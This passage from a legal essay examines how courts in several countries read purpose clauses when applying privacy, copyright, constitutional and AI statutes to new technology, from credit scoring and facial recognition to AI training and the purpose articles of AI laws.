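The CJEU addressed how much a company must explain, a question *SCHUFA* had left open, in a case from Austria. A mobile phone operator there had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, a post on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form.

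The aim of letting people challenge decisions both widens and narrows this duty. A general description of credit scoring would not be enough, because a customer could not tell from it which facts had counted against her. But the company need not publish its algorithm, since few customers could use a page of formulas to contest a refusal. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to an authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side. Courts can use an aim to measure a duty this way only when the aim is fairly concrete; an aim such as "protecting privacy" would not have shown the Court how much detail an explanation needs.

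### Facial recognition

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media. Its customers, mainly police forces and other government agencies, upload a picture of someone and receive matching images with links to where they appeared. Privacy regulators in several jurisdictions ordered Clearview to stop collecting photographs of residents, and the company replied that the local laws did not apply to it.

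In the UK, the Information Commissioner fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. The stated aim of the British version of the GDPR is to protect people's fundamental rights, particularly their right to the protection of personal data. The regulation covers a foreign company without a British office if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. A first tribunal ruled for Clearview in 2023 because its customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies, whose activities the tribunal considered outside the regulation.

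The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that the exclusion for state activities does not protect a private company that sells services to foreign states. It also read "monitoring" broadly, to include automatically collecting and sorting data that someone may use later, even if no human is watching. A recital supported this reading, because it refers to the potential later use of techniques for profiling people. The Upper Tribunal decided only that the law applied, and sent the case back to the first tribunal to consider whether Clearview had broken it.

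The Canadian cases depended on an exception for "publicly available" information. Alberta and British Columbia each have a Personal Information Protection Act whose purpose clause recognises both the right of individuals to have their information protected and the need of organisations to collect and use information for reasonable purposes. Both Acts require consent but exempt publicly available information, which regulations define by referring to publications such as magazines, books and newspapers. Clearview argued that photographs on open websites fell within this exception. The provinces' privacy commissioners disagreed. They reasoned that exceptions to privacy statutes should be narrow because those statutes have a nearly constitutional status in Canada, and that social media pages are quite different from newspapers.

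Judges upheld the commissioners' interpretation in British Columbia in December 2024 and in Alberta in May 2025. They asked only whether it was reasonable, so these rulings are weaker evidence of what the Acts mean than a court's own interpretation would be. The Alberta judge also found that the narrow exception violated freedom of expression, because it would restrict ordinary search engines as well as Clearview. He struck out the reference to magazines, books and newspapers, which left the word "publication" with its ordinary meaning. This was of limited help to Clearview, because the Act separately limits organisations to reasonable purposes, and the commissioner had found that Clearview's purpose was not reasonable.

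From 2018 to 2021, Bunnings, an Australian chain of hardware stores, scanned the faces of customers entering dozens of its shops and compared them with a list of people it associated with theft or violence. The system deleted the data within milliseconds if it found no match. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner ruled that Bunnings had breached the Privacy Act by collecting sensitive information without consent. The Act's objects include promoting the protection of privacy and recognising that this protection is "balanced with the interests of entities in carrying out their functions or activities".

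The Administrative Review Tribunal partly reversed the Commissioner in February 2026. It agreed with her that holding a face scan for a few milliseconds is still "collection", so the Act applied to every shopper. But it held that Bunnings did not need consent, because the Act has exceptions for serious threats to safety and suspected unlawful activity, and Bunnings had reason to think the scans were necessary to protect its staff and customers. It also found that Bunnings had not told customers enough about what it was doing.

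### Protection and privilege

In each of the privacy cases the law covered the new technology, while Thaler's attempt to extend the Patents Act failed. This may be because judges extend a law more readily to protect people than to grant someone a privilege. The older cases offer some support for this explanation. Companies failed to extend a tax exemption in *Yazoo* and a right of access to city property in *Telus*, while the judges in *Quintavalle* extended the legal protection of embryos to cloned embryos.

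There is a reasonable argument for reading laws that grant privileges more strictly than laws that protect people. A patent lets its holder restrain everyone else, and they are not in court when a judge decides whether to create a new kind of patent. But protective laws also impose burdens, as they did on SCHUFA and Clearview, and arguments from a law's protective aim have often failed, including those made for the suspect in *Carr* and by the drug regulators in *Brown & Williamson*.

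The wording of the provisions explains more. "Decision", "monitoring" and "collection" describe activities that a machine can carry out for the company that runs it. "Inventor" appears in a list of people who can hold or pass on legal rights, which a machine can't do. A court could therefore extend the privacy laws to AI without affecting the surrounding provisions, while Beach had to work out how someone could derive title from a machine that had never held it.

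The consequences of the narrow reading also matter. In *SCHUFA* the Court could show that OQ would have had nobody to turn to. On the first tribunal's view, people in the UK would have had no claim under the GDPR against a company holding their photographs. By contrast, the owner of an inventive machine may have been able to get a patent by claiming to be the inventor personally, and neither the appeal court nor the High Court would assume that such a claim would fail. If an Australian court rejects such a claim from someone who used AI, the gap that troubled Edelman will be real, and Beach's argument from section 2A will be harder to dismiss.

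These few rulings come from different legal systems, and regulators choose which companies to pursue. The rulings are consistent with a preference for extending laws that protect people over laws that grant privileges, but they don't establish one. A litigant who wants to extend an old law to AI would do better to show a specific gap in it than to stress how worthy its aim is.

### Clauses that name both privacy and business

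The exact wording of a purpose clause matters even when it states two competing aims and each side can quote the one that favours it. The two Canadian clauses describe the individual's right without qualification but recognise the needs of organisations only where their purposes are reasonable. They gave Clearview little support, because it first had to show that copying billions of faces was reasonable. The Australian clause has no such condition. It refers to the interests of entities in carrying out their functions, and running a safe shop is plainly one of a retailer's functions.

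Even so, Bunnings would have had a weak case under the objects clause alone. It needed the exceptions for safety and unlawful activity, which contain their own tests of necessity. If the Act had lacked those exceptions, the word "balanced" could hardly have created them, for the same reason that a policy statement could not give the FCC a power in *Comcast*. If the objects clause had mentioned only privacy, a judge might have read the exceptions more narrowly, but a shop whose staff faced violence would still have had a serious argument under them.

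The GDPR also has two aims. Its full title refers to the protection of people and the free movement of personal data, and credit agencies depend on the second. When the Court of Justice interpreted "decision" in *SCHUFA*, it did not mention free movement. It relied on the aim of Article 22, which is to protect people, rather than the aims of the whole regulation. A business that hopes to benefit from one of the aims in a purpose clause may therefore find that the court relies on a more specific purpose that excludes that aim.

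## Constitutional and treaty purposes as limits on lawmakers and technology

A legislature that dislikes how judges have used a purpose clause can rewrite the clause, as Congress did in 2008 when it rejected *Sutton*. It usually cannot rewrite a constitution or a treaty on its own, so a purpose stated in one can limit lawmakers as well as regulators. How much it limits them depends largely on who decides whether a law serves that purpose.

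Purpose clauses are rare in the US Constitution. *Eldred Golan and their Aftermath* (2024), an article in a copyright law journal, counts only two besides the Preamble: the copyright and patent clause and the Second Amendment.

### The power to promote progress

Article I of the Constitution lets Congress "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts" by giving authors and inventors exclusive rights to their writings and discoveries "for limited Times". Copyright is meant to promote "Science", which here means knowledge and learning in general, and patents are meant to promote "useful Arts".

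These opening words are part of the sentence that grants the power, whereas the preamble in *Yazoo* came before the law began. Read literally, the sentence gives Congress the power to promote progress, and copyrights and patents are the means. Proposals that James Madison and Charles Pinckney made at the 1787 convention have also led some legal historians to conclude that the framers intended the words as a limit.

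In *Graham v. John Deere Co.* (1966), a dispute over a spring clamp that let a plough ride over rocks, the Supreme Court called the Constitution's patent and copyright clause "both a grant of power and a limitation". The English Crown had once rewarded court favourites with monopolies over goods that the public already enjoyed. Justice Clark wrote that Congress could not do the same, because it "may not overreach the restraints imposed by the stated constitutional purpose". In particular, it could not authorise patents that would take existing knowledge out of the public domain, the stock of works and ideas that anyone may use.

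But Clark invalidated the patent on the clamp, not a law. He relied on the Patent Act of 1952, which already excluded obvious inventions, and used the constitutional purpose to explain why that exclusion should stay strict. He also accepted that Congress could choose the policy that "in its judgment, best effectuates the constitutional aim". *Graham* left open what a court should do if Congress's judgment seemed wrong.

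### Longer copyrights and restored ones

That question reached the Court after Congress extended copyrights by twenty years in 1998, so most would last until seventy years after the author's death. The extension covered existing works as well as new ones. Eric Eldred, who published old books online, sued with others who relied on works no longer in copyright. They argued that extending an existing book's copyright cannot encourage anyone to write it, and therefore cannot promote progress.

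In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), Justice Ginsburg upheld the extension for a majority of seven. The challengers conceded that the clause's opening words were not an enforceable limit by themselves, and argued only that they should shape the meaning of "limited Times". Ginsburg replied that choosing the means to the clause's objectives is "generally for Congress, not the courts". She asked only whether Congress could rationally have thought the law would promote progress, and found that it could. The EU had adopted the same term in 1993 and denied it to works from countries with shorter terms, so the extension would give American authors longer protection in Europe. It might also encourage owners to invest in restoring old works.

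Ginsburg's strongest evidence was that Congress had applied each of its earlier general extensions, in 1831, 1909 and 1976, to existing copyrights. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized her for relying so heavily on history that she gave little analysis of the clause's own words.

Justice Breyer, dissenting in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), would have examined the extension's benefit to the public much more closely. He relied on economists' calculations that the new term was worth 99.8 percent as much to an owner as a perpetual copyright. Ginsburg answered that on the same assumptions the 1976 term had been worth 99.4 percent, and doubted that the framers "thought in terms of the calculator rather than the calendar". Her reply is fair to anyone who accepts the 1976 law, but it also suggests that Congress could keep lengthening copyrights for a long time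 before a court would intervene.

Nine years later, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Congress to do something very close to what Clark had said it could not. A 1994 law gave copyright to foreign works that had been free to use in the United States, including Prokofiev's *Peter and the Wolf*. Conductors who had performed such music without paying challenged the law. In *Golan v. Holder* (2012), Ginsburg, again writing for the majority, dismissed Clark's sentence about the public domain as dictum, a remark not needed to decide the case. She also held that Congress may promote knowledge by helping existing works to spread, not only by encouraging new ones. The Court would not second-guess Congress's judgment that full compliance with an international copyright treaty could open foreign markets to American authors.

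The purpose remains a limit in theory, but under these rulings a law would have to be irrational to exceed it. Stack's canon would probably have produced the same results, since longer copyrights may not advance knowledge but don't defeat that aim either. Schauer's stricter reasoning would have given Eldred a better chance, at least against the extension for existing works.

The clause's other words have constrained Congress more. In 1879 the Court struck down a federal trademark law because a trademark is neither an author's writing nor an inventor's discovery. In 1991 it relied on the words "Authors" and "Writings" to deny copyright to material that shows no creativity. The Heritage Foundation's *Patent and Copyright Clause* notes that courts have been wary of applying every limit that lawyers might find in the wording. Courts have been least willing to apply limits that would require them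 to judge whether a policy works.

### A machine as an author

Stephen Thaler, who failed to patent his machine's inventions in Australia, also asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named a program, the Creativity Machine, as the picture's only author. The Office refused because no human had created it.

Judge Millett, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Copyright Act does not define "author", but a copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, some rights pass to the author's widow or children, and an owner must sign to transfer a copyright. These provisions would make little sense if an author could be a machine. The Copyright Office had also required a human author since 1973, and Millett inferred that Congress adopted this meaning when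 it passed the Act in 1976.

Thaler argued that the rule would discourage people from building and using creative machines. Millett agreed that copyright exists for the public's benefit, but pointed out that machines "do not respond to economic incentives" and that people who use AI as a tool can still obtain copyright. This does not fully answer Thaler, because the owner of a system that works unaided does respond to incentives but gets no copyright. Millett's better answer was that if the rule did hold back new work, Congress should decide whether to change it. Justice Beach had relied on a similar purpose to read "inventor" broadly, but Millett, like the judges who reversed him, thought the surrounding provisions had settled the question.

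The Copyright Office had also argued that the Constitution requires a human author. Millett did not rule on this argument, because the Act was enough to decide the case. In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Abbott asked the Supreme Court on Thaler's behalf to consider AI works made without "a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The Court declined to hear the case, according to *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a note by the law firm Knobbe Martens.

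If Congress extended copyright to works that machines make alone, the constitutional aim of promoting progress would probably not be an obstacle after *Eldred*, since Congress could rationally expect such copyrights to attract investment in AI. The word "Authors" in the Constitution would be a more serious obstacle.

### Training and fair use

The constitutional purpose has had more influence on disputes over AI training, because it helps explain fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four statutory factors, including the copier's purpose and the effect on the market for the original. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody, the Supreme Court explained that copyright needs some room for fair use to promote progress. A judge can therefore ask whether enforcing a copyright would hold back the kind of work that copyright is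 meant to encourage.

Two federal judges in California considered this within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge Alsup held that the training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, and Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The authors feared that AI would produce a huge number of competing books. Alsup compared their concern to objecting that schools teach children to write well. In his view, the Copyright Act aims to advance original works, not to protect authors from competition.

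Judge Chhabria rejected that comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta* because a model lets one person generate countless competing works with little effort, which teaching schoolchildren to write well does not. He thought this could destroy much of the incentive for people to write, which he considered copyright's main concern. Meta still won. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks such lawsuits, he found the use highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books. The thirteen authors therefore needed a decisive case on market harm, but the record contained no evidence of such harm.

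Both judges reasoned from the same aim, but Alsup focused mainly on the new works the technology would make possible, and Chhabria on the people who might stop writing. The Constitution refers to progress but doesn't specify whether to measure it by the number of works, their quality or the number of people who can make a living writing them. Evidence of how book sales and authors' incomes change would help a court more than further study of the Constitution's wording.

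Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes a September 2026 decision as the first appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search engine. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and drew many of the questions in them from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points on Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. ROSS told the court that its use had "radically promoted scientific progress" (quoted in Law360, *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ*, 2025).

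The argument failed in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.* (2026), where Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. But she noted that ROSS's AI was not generative. It only returned passages from judges' opinions, so the ruling does not settle the disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria about models that write new text.

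Groups on each side still considered the ruling important. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) welcomed it for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called it a disservice to fair use. In October the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief in the New York litigation against OpenAI, arguing that training does not serve a transformative purpose and that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* should not help OpenAI. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs had asked Chhabria in June for permission to appeal, as MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reported. They told him that judges had already given different answers, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

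### The Second Amendment and stun guns

The Second Amendment begins "A well regulated Militia, being necessary to the security of a free State", and then protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court considered whether the opening words limit the right to militia service. Dick Heller carried a gun as a special police officer and wanted to keep a handgun at home, which District law forbade.

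Justice Scalia, writing for a majority of five, ruled for Heller. He divided the amendment into a prefatory clause, which "announces a purpose", and an operative clause, which contains the right. In his view, the prefatory clause can resolve an ambiguity in the operative clause but cannot otherwise limit or expand it. He therefore began with the operative clause and found an individual right to have weapons, above all for self-defence. He returned to the militia only afterwards, to check that his reading was consistent with the announced purpose, and concluded that it was because citizens who own guns can form a militia if they need one.

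Justice Stevens objected in dissent that this order of reading left the opening words with almost no effect. He thought they showed that the drafters feared Congress would disarm the state militias, and he noted that the drafters did not mention hunting or self-defence. His approach is closer to Schauer's, because it treats a right with a stated reason as different from a right without one. Scalia's approach applies the prefatory-materials canon to a constitution.

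Grammar supports Scalia's reading in *Heller* more than it would support a similar reading of the copyright clause. The Second Amendment still states a complete command without its preface, but without the words "to promote the Progress of Science", the copyright clause no longer states what Congress has power to do. Yet the Court gave both purposes little independent force. This left Congress with more power in *Eldred* but legislatures with less in *Heller*, because a militia purpose would have narrowed a right that restrains them.

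In *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court applied *Heller* to a newer weapon. Jaime Caetano carried a stun gun, which disables a person with an electric shock, for protection against a violent former boyfriend. Massachusetts banned private possession of stun guns. The state's highest court upheld her conviction, partly because stun guns did not exist when the states ratified the Second Amendment and partly because nothing in the record suggested soldiers could readily use them.

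The Supreme Court set the decision aside in a short unsigned opinion. *Heller* had already held that the amendment extends to bearable arms invented since the eighteenth century, and had rejected the idea that it protects only weapons useful in war. The second point mattered because, if the militia clause's purpose had limited the right, a stun gun would have been a poor candidate for protection, however common it became. The Court returned the case to Massachusetts without deciding whether the ban was constitutional, and the state's highest court struck down the ban in a different case in 2018.

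"Arms" could cover a stun gun because the word describes what a thing is for rather than how it works. If courts had limited the right to technology that existed at the founding, it would have shrunk as weapons changed.

### Tobacco advertising and the EU's power over the market

The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it power, and the treaties often attach an aim to that power. Lawyers call the treaty article that supports a law its legal basis. The EU now regulates products mostly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). This article allows the EU to harmonise national laws if the measure's object is the establishment and functioning of the internal market, in which goods and services move freely between member states. The aim is a condition of the power, like the requirement in the Anthropic statutes that an exclusion reduce supply chain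 risk.

The Court of Justice enforced this condition in *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), usually called *Tobacco Advertising*. A 1998 directive banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaty did not allow the EU to harmonise national laws simply to protect health, so the directive's recitals said it removed barriers to trade. Germany argued that its real aim was to protect health.

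The judges held that health could be a decisive factor in a market measure, provided the measure actually helped the market. They then compared the directive's contents with its stated aim. A ban on tobacco advertisements in magazines might help, since a magazine legal in one country might otherwise be illegal in a neighbouring one. But the directive also covered posters, cinema advertisements, and café parasols and ashtrays, where a ban did nothing to help trade. The directive let states impose stricter rules, so a product that complied with it could still face a barrier at the border.

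The Court of Justice annulled the whole directive. It reasoned that if Article 114's predecessor covered every rule affecting the market, the EU would have a general power to regulate, which the member states had never granted. The directive had to actually contribute to the market, and a recital claiming that it did was not enough. American judges reviewing a copyright law ask only whether Congress could rationally believe that it promotes progress.

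EU lawmakers have fared better in later cases. In 2003 they replaced the directive with a narrower one on the press, radio, the internet and cross-border sponsorship. Germany sued again and lost in 2006. The Court also upheld EU limits on mobile roaming charges in 2010. The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill has described the case law as a "drafting guide", because lawmakers can learn from it which market problems to identify if they want a law to survive. The need to identify such problems constrains laws with no cross-border effects, but it only modestly limits laws on a technology that companies sell across Europe.

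### The legal bases of the AI Act

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114. The Act's recitals explain that some member states had begun to consider their own AI rules, and that differing rules could divide the market and leave companies uncertain about their duties. The Court allows lawmakers to act before barriers in the market appear, as long as those barriers are likely.

This justification fits much of the Act well. Without the Act, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would face up to twenty-seven sets of rules on testing and documentation. The justification fits the Act's fundamental-rights rules less well. Under Article 27, for example, a public welfare office will have to assess how a high-risk AI system may affect people's rights before using it. The office is not selling anything, and its assessment does not make the system easier to sell in other member states.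 Article 114 requires the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to aim for a high level of health, safety, environmental and consumer protection in its proposals, but it does not mention fundamental rights.

The Act's outright bans raise a related problem. Banning social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people's conduct and treats them badly in unrelated settings, does little to help trade in social scoring systems. But the Court has held that a market measure may ban a product altogether, and in 2004 it upheld the EU's ban on most oral tobacco. One rule for the whole market can prevent the trade barriers that would arise if some countries banned a product and others allowed it.

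*Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2003) gives the EU an even better precedent. The case concerned the 1995 data protection directive, which the GDPR later replaced. The directive protected a fundamental right but rested on the market power. The Court applied the directive to an Austrian law that required public bodies to report the pay of their highest earners, although the link with trade between countries was remote. It held that a law based on the market power does not need such a link in every situation it covers. If the Court took the same view of the AI Act, it would probably ask whether the Act as a whole helps the market, and would not strike out Article 27 just because it covers welfare offices, which are not businesses.

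Listing fundamental rights among the aims in Article 1 of the Act does not strengthen this defence, because a law cannot expand its own legal basis by declaring a broader purpose.

Member states had until the autumn of 2024 to challenge the Act's legal basis directly. If an authority enforces the Act against a company, the company can still raise the issue by asking a national court to refer it to the Court of Justice. A challenge to the whole Act would be weak. A challenge to a particular duty unrelated to commerce would be stronger, though *Österreichischer Rundfunk* would still make it difficult.

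The market purpose also limits what member states may do. The Act's first recital states that they may not add restrictions on the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act authorises it. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021, when the Act was still a draft, that this could block legitimate national policies on AI. The final Act lets states give workers more protection against their employers' use of AI, but a state that wanted stricter rules for landlords or schools might have to show that the Act leaves room for them. The Act may therefore prevent governments from giving people more protection from AI than it provides, because its legal basis is meant to produce uniform rules.

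The Act's second legal basis, Article 16 TFEU, gives the EU power to protect personal data. It supports a few of the Act's rules on policing, including restrictions on police use of remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in public places. Because Denmark and Ireland have special arrangements on police and criminal justice, these rules do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part, according to the recitals. If the EU had been able to base the same restrictions on Article 114, they would have applied in both countries.

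### Technology in the service of people in Chile

In 2021 Chile added a purpose for technology to its constitution. The amendment, to the article that protects life and physical and mental integrity, requires scientific and technological development to be "at the service of people". It also requires the legislature to regulate how technology may be used on people and, in particular, to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

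Guido Girardi, the amendment's leading supporter in the Senate, brought the first important case under it after he left office. He bought the Insight headset from Emotiv, an American company. It records electrical signals from the brain through sensors on the scalp, and Emotiv markets it to people who want to track their attention or stress. Girardi used a free account, which stored his recordings on Emotiv's servers but did not let him export them. He complained that the company kept his brain data without adequate protection and could use it for research.

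Emotiv replied that Girardi had accepted its terms and that it anonymized data before using it for research. A court of appeal in Santiago sided with the company in May 2023, but Chile's Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling in August. It held that Emotiv needed specific consent for research, which accepting general terms did not provide. It also reasoned that when a technology reaches a part of the person that was once wholly private, the authorities should examine it before people use it. The Court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to assess the headset.

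The amendment clearly influenced the Court, but the words about serving people did not decide the case alone. The judges also relied on the specific reference to brain activity, the constitutional right to privacy and an existing law on research involving humans. A court would find it much harder to apply "at the service of people" to a delivery robot that puts couriers out of work but brings cheap food to housebound people, because the phrase does not rank one group's interests above the other's.

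Chile's clause gives the legislature a task, while the American and European ones limit an existing power. Chile's Congress had not yet passed a law to carry out that task when Girardi sued. The Supreme Court still ruled against a private company, which it could do because Chileans can bring a protection action, a fast constitutional remedy, against anyone who violates certain rights. The US copyright clause gives a reader no comparable claim against a publisher. The ruling had a narrow reach because Chilean judgments generally bind only the parties, and it did not prohibit the sale of the headset.

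### Proposals in Greece and Brazil

The idea that technology should serve people is older than modern AI. The first article of France's 1978 data protection law puts information technology "at the service of every citizen", and a recital of the GDPR similarly refers to serving mankind. Attempts to place this idea above ordinary legislation are newer. The Greek government has proposed a clause on AI, similar in spirit to Chile's, as part of a wider revision of the constitution. Greece's revision procedure is deliberately slow, because one parliament decides which provisions need revision and the next elected parliament decides on the new text.

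In Brazil, senators proposed an amendment in 2023 that would add mental integrity and algorithmic transparency to the constitution's list of fundamental rights. That same year, the state of Rio Grande do Sul added protection for neurorights, meaning rights over one's own brain and mental life, to its constitution. The Brazilian proposal would give judges a more definite rule than a general duty to serve people. If an algorithm denied someone a public benefit, that person could ask a court to make the agency explain how the system works. Under a clause like the first sentence of Chile's, the same person would have to persuade the court that the system does not serve people, and the agency could point to everyone who received a benefit sooner because of it.

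## What AI statutes say about their own purposes

AI laws often state their aims but seldom explain how judges should use them. The table compares six enacted laws and one draft, Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. None of the seven ranks its aims or specifies which should prevail if two conflict.

| Text | Form of the statement | Aims named | Instruction to courts |
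|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 1(1) | Enacted, and repeated in a recital | Protection and innovation | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 1 | Enacted | Protection and national competitiveness | None |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act, Article 1 | Enacted | Promotion of AI | None |
| Texas AI act, section 551.003 | Enacted | Protection and innovation | Construe broadly to promote the aims |
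| California SB 53 (frontier AI) | Enacted findings | Protection and innovation | Construe liberally to carry out the aims |
| California SB 896 (state agencies) | Enacted findings | Protection and innovation | None |
| Canada's draft act, section 4 | Never enacted | Protection and uniform rules for trade | None |

### Protection, markets and competitiveness

*Article 1*, on the European Commission's website, begins by giving the EU AI Act two aims, which are to improve the internal market and to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The Act is to achieve them "while ensuring a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights, and while supporting innovation. A rights group could argue that "while ensuring" makes protection a condition, so market growth that weakens protection doesn't fulfil the Act's purpose. A company could answer that the market is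 mentioned first and that a "high" level of protection need not be the highest possible.

The Act's first recital supports the rights group slightly more than Article 1 does. In *Recital 1*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, protecting people against "the harmful effects of AI systems" is a separate aim, alongside supporting innovation. In Article 1, the same phrase only describes what health, safety and rights need protection from. Under *Nilsson*, a judge could use the recital to explain the article but not to depart from it.

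South Korea's clause seems to reverse the EU's order. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, states the law's purpose as protecting human rights and dignity and improving the quality of life, "while strengthening national competitiveness". That "while" is a poor basis for ranking the aims, because the translators chose the word and the Korean sentence joins its aims with ordinary conjunctions. A court is also unlikely to base a decision on the grammar of one language version of the EU Act.

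People have already begun to base arguments on the Korean purpose clause. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), by an American technology think tank, lists the law's goals as safeguarding human rights, "driving innovation that improves quality of life" and strengthening competitiveness. It urges the National Assembly to serve those goals by narrowing the law's broad definitions, including its definition of an AI system. "Innovation" is ITIF's word; Article 1 refers only to the "sound development" of AI. ITIF was sensible to address legislators, because a judge would struggle to justify a narrower definition from a clause that starts with human rights.

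The Korean law reserves its strictest duties for "high-impact AI", meaning systems that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in a listed area, such as health care, hiring or lending. The last item on the list lets the government add areas by Presidential Decree if they have a significant impact on life, physical safety and basic human rights. That criterion repeats the protective half of Article 1 but omits competitiveness. A company could still cite competitiveness as a reason not to add an area, but the item doesn't require the government to consider it.

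Korean legislators amended the law on 31 December 2025, three weeks before it took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, they enlarged the mandate of the national AI committee, defined "training data" and created a legal basis for AI research institutes. The amended law still opens with a purpose article. Its contents list, published under the name of the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), has seventeen articles on developing the technology and the industry and ten on ethics and trustworthiness. These counts are a crude measure of priorities, since one article that carries a fine can matter more than several that provide for support.

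Japan's clause is the least protective. In Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the official English version, the law's purpose is to promote AI research and use in order to improve citizens' lives and develop the national economy. Harms first appear among the basic principles, in Article 3(4), which mentions crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. The government had risk in mind when it proposed the law, noting in its outline on the Japanese Law Translation site that "many citizens are concerned about AI" and calling for a law to promote innovation while mitigating risks. The OECD also describes the law as having both aims. But Article 1 includes only the promotion of innovation, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* is right to call the law "innovation-first".

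The omission has little practical effect because the law imposes few duties on businesses. Article 7 directs them to endeavour to use AI actively and to cooperate with government measures. Article 16 requires the government to analyse cases where AI infringes people's rights and to give guidance or advice. The law contains no prohibition for a judge to interpret more broadly or narrowly. Japanese and Korean statutes also conventionally open with a purpose article, so the presence of one is weak evidence that legislators gave it much thought.

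### The Texas instruction to judges

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 551.003, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), requires that the act "be broadly construed and applied to promote its underlying purposes". It lists four:

- advancing the responsible development and use of AI
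- protecting people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" of AI
- providing transparency about those risks
- giving reasonable notice when state agencies use AI or are considering it

The legislature enacted this section as an instruction, so a textualist can't treat it as a mere preface. It applies whether or not the operative words are unclear, which makes it closer to Australia's section 15AA than to the prefatory-materials canon.

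Texas courts have long experience with nearly identical words. The state's main consumer protection law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act of 1973, tells courts to construe it liberally to promote its underlying purposes. In *Cameron v. Terrell & Garrett* (1981), a couple had bought a house after the seller's estate agent overstated its size. The agent argued that they were not its consumers because they had not hired it. The Texas Supreme Court let them sue, saying the instruction required courts to apply the Act as comprehensively as possible "without doing any violence to its terms". In *Amstadt v. U.S. Brass* (1996), the same court refused to extend the Act to companies that had made leaky plumbing, or the materials for it, but had played no part in selling the homes. The instruction thus helped plaintiffs whom the definitions already covered on a fair reading, but it did not remove the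 Act's limits. Texas judges now read statutes more literally than they did in 1981, so *Cameron* may be as far as they will take the instruction.

Most prohibitions in the AI act depend on intent, which limits how much a broad reading can achieve. Suppose a firm buys hiring software that rejects far more women than men, though nobody meant it to. The act's second listed purpose is to protect people from reasonably foreseeable risks of AI, and this is one of them. But section 552.056 forbids only systems that someone develops or deploys "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and adds that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show that intent. A judge who applied the section to this firm would be rewriting it.

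Colorado's AI Act of 2024, since replaced, had no purpose clause, but it used almost the same phrase as the Texas statute in an operative duty. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination, and a careless firm could have breached that duty. In Texas, the words about foreseeable risk only guide the interpretation of other provisions.

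The Texas act contains a second rule of construction that works against the first. Under section 552.002, courts may not construe the chapter of prohibitions to impose a requirement that "adversely affects the rights or freedoms of any person". Read literally, this rule would nullify the chapter, because every prohibition reduces the freedom of whoever must obey it. The enacted purposes canon gives a court good reason to reject that reading, because nullifying the chapter would defeat the act's aim of protecting people. The section more plausibly applies to disputes over free speech, which it expressly mentions.

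A broad reading may even help defendants, because section 551.003 applies to the whole act, including its defences. Under one defence, a company is not liable if "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way. Developers can argue that courts should read this defence broadly to advance the responsible development of AI. The first two purposes then support opposite results, and the instruction contains no rule for choosing between them.

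The act also creates a Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, whose first listed aim is to "ensure" that AI systems in the state are ethical and serve the public's best interest. Section 554.103 bars the council from adopting binding rules or guidance and from exercising any power the chapter does not grant. If the council tried to order a company to change its product, it would have a weaker legal case than the FCC had in *Comcast*.

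### Findings in California and a draft in Canada
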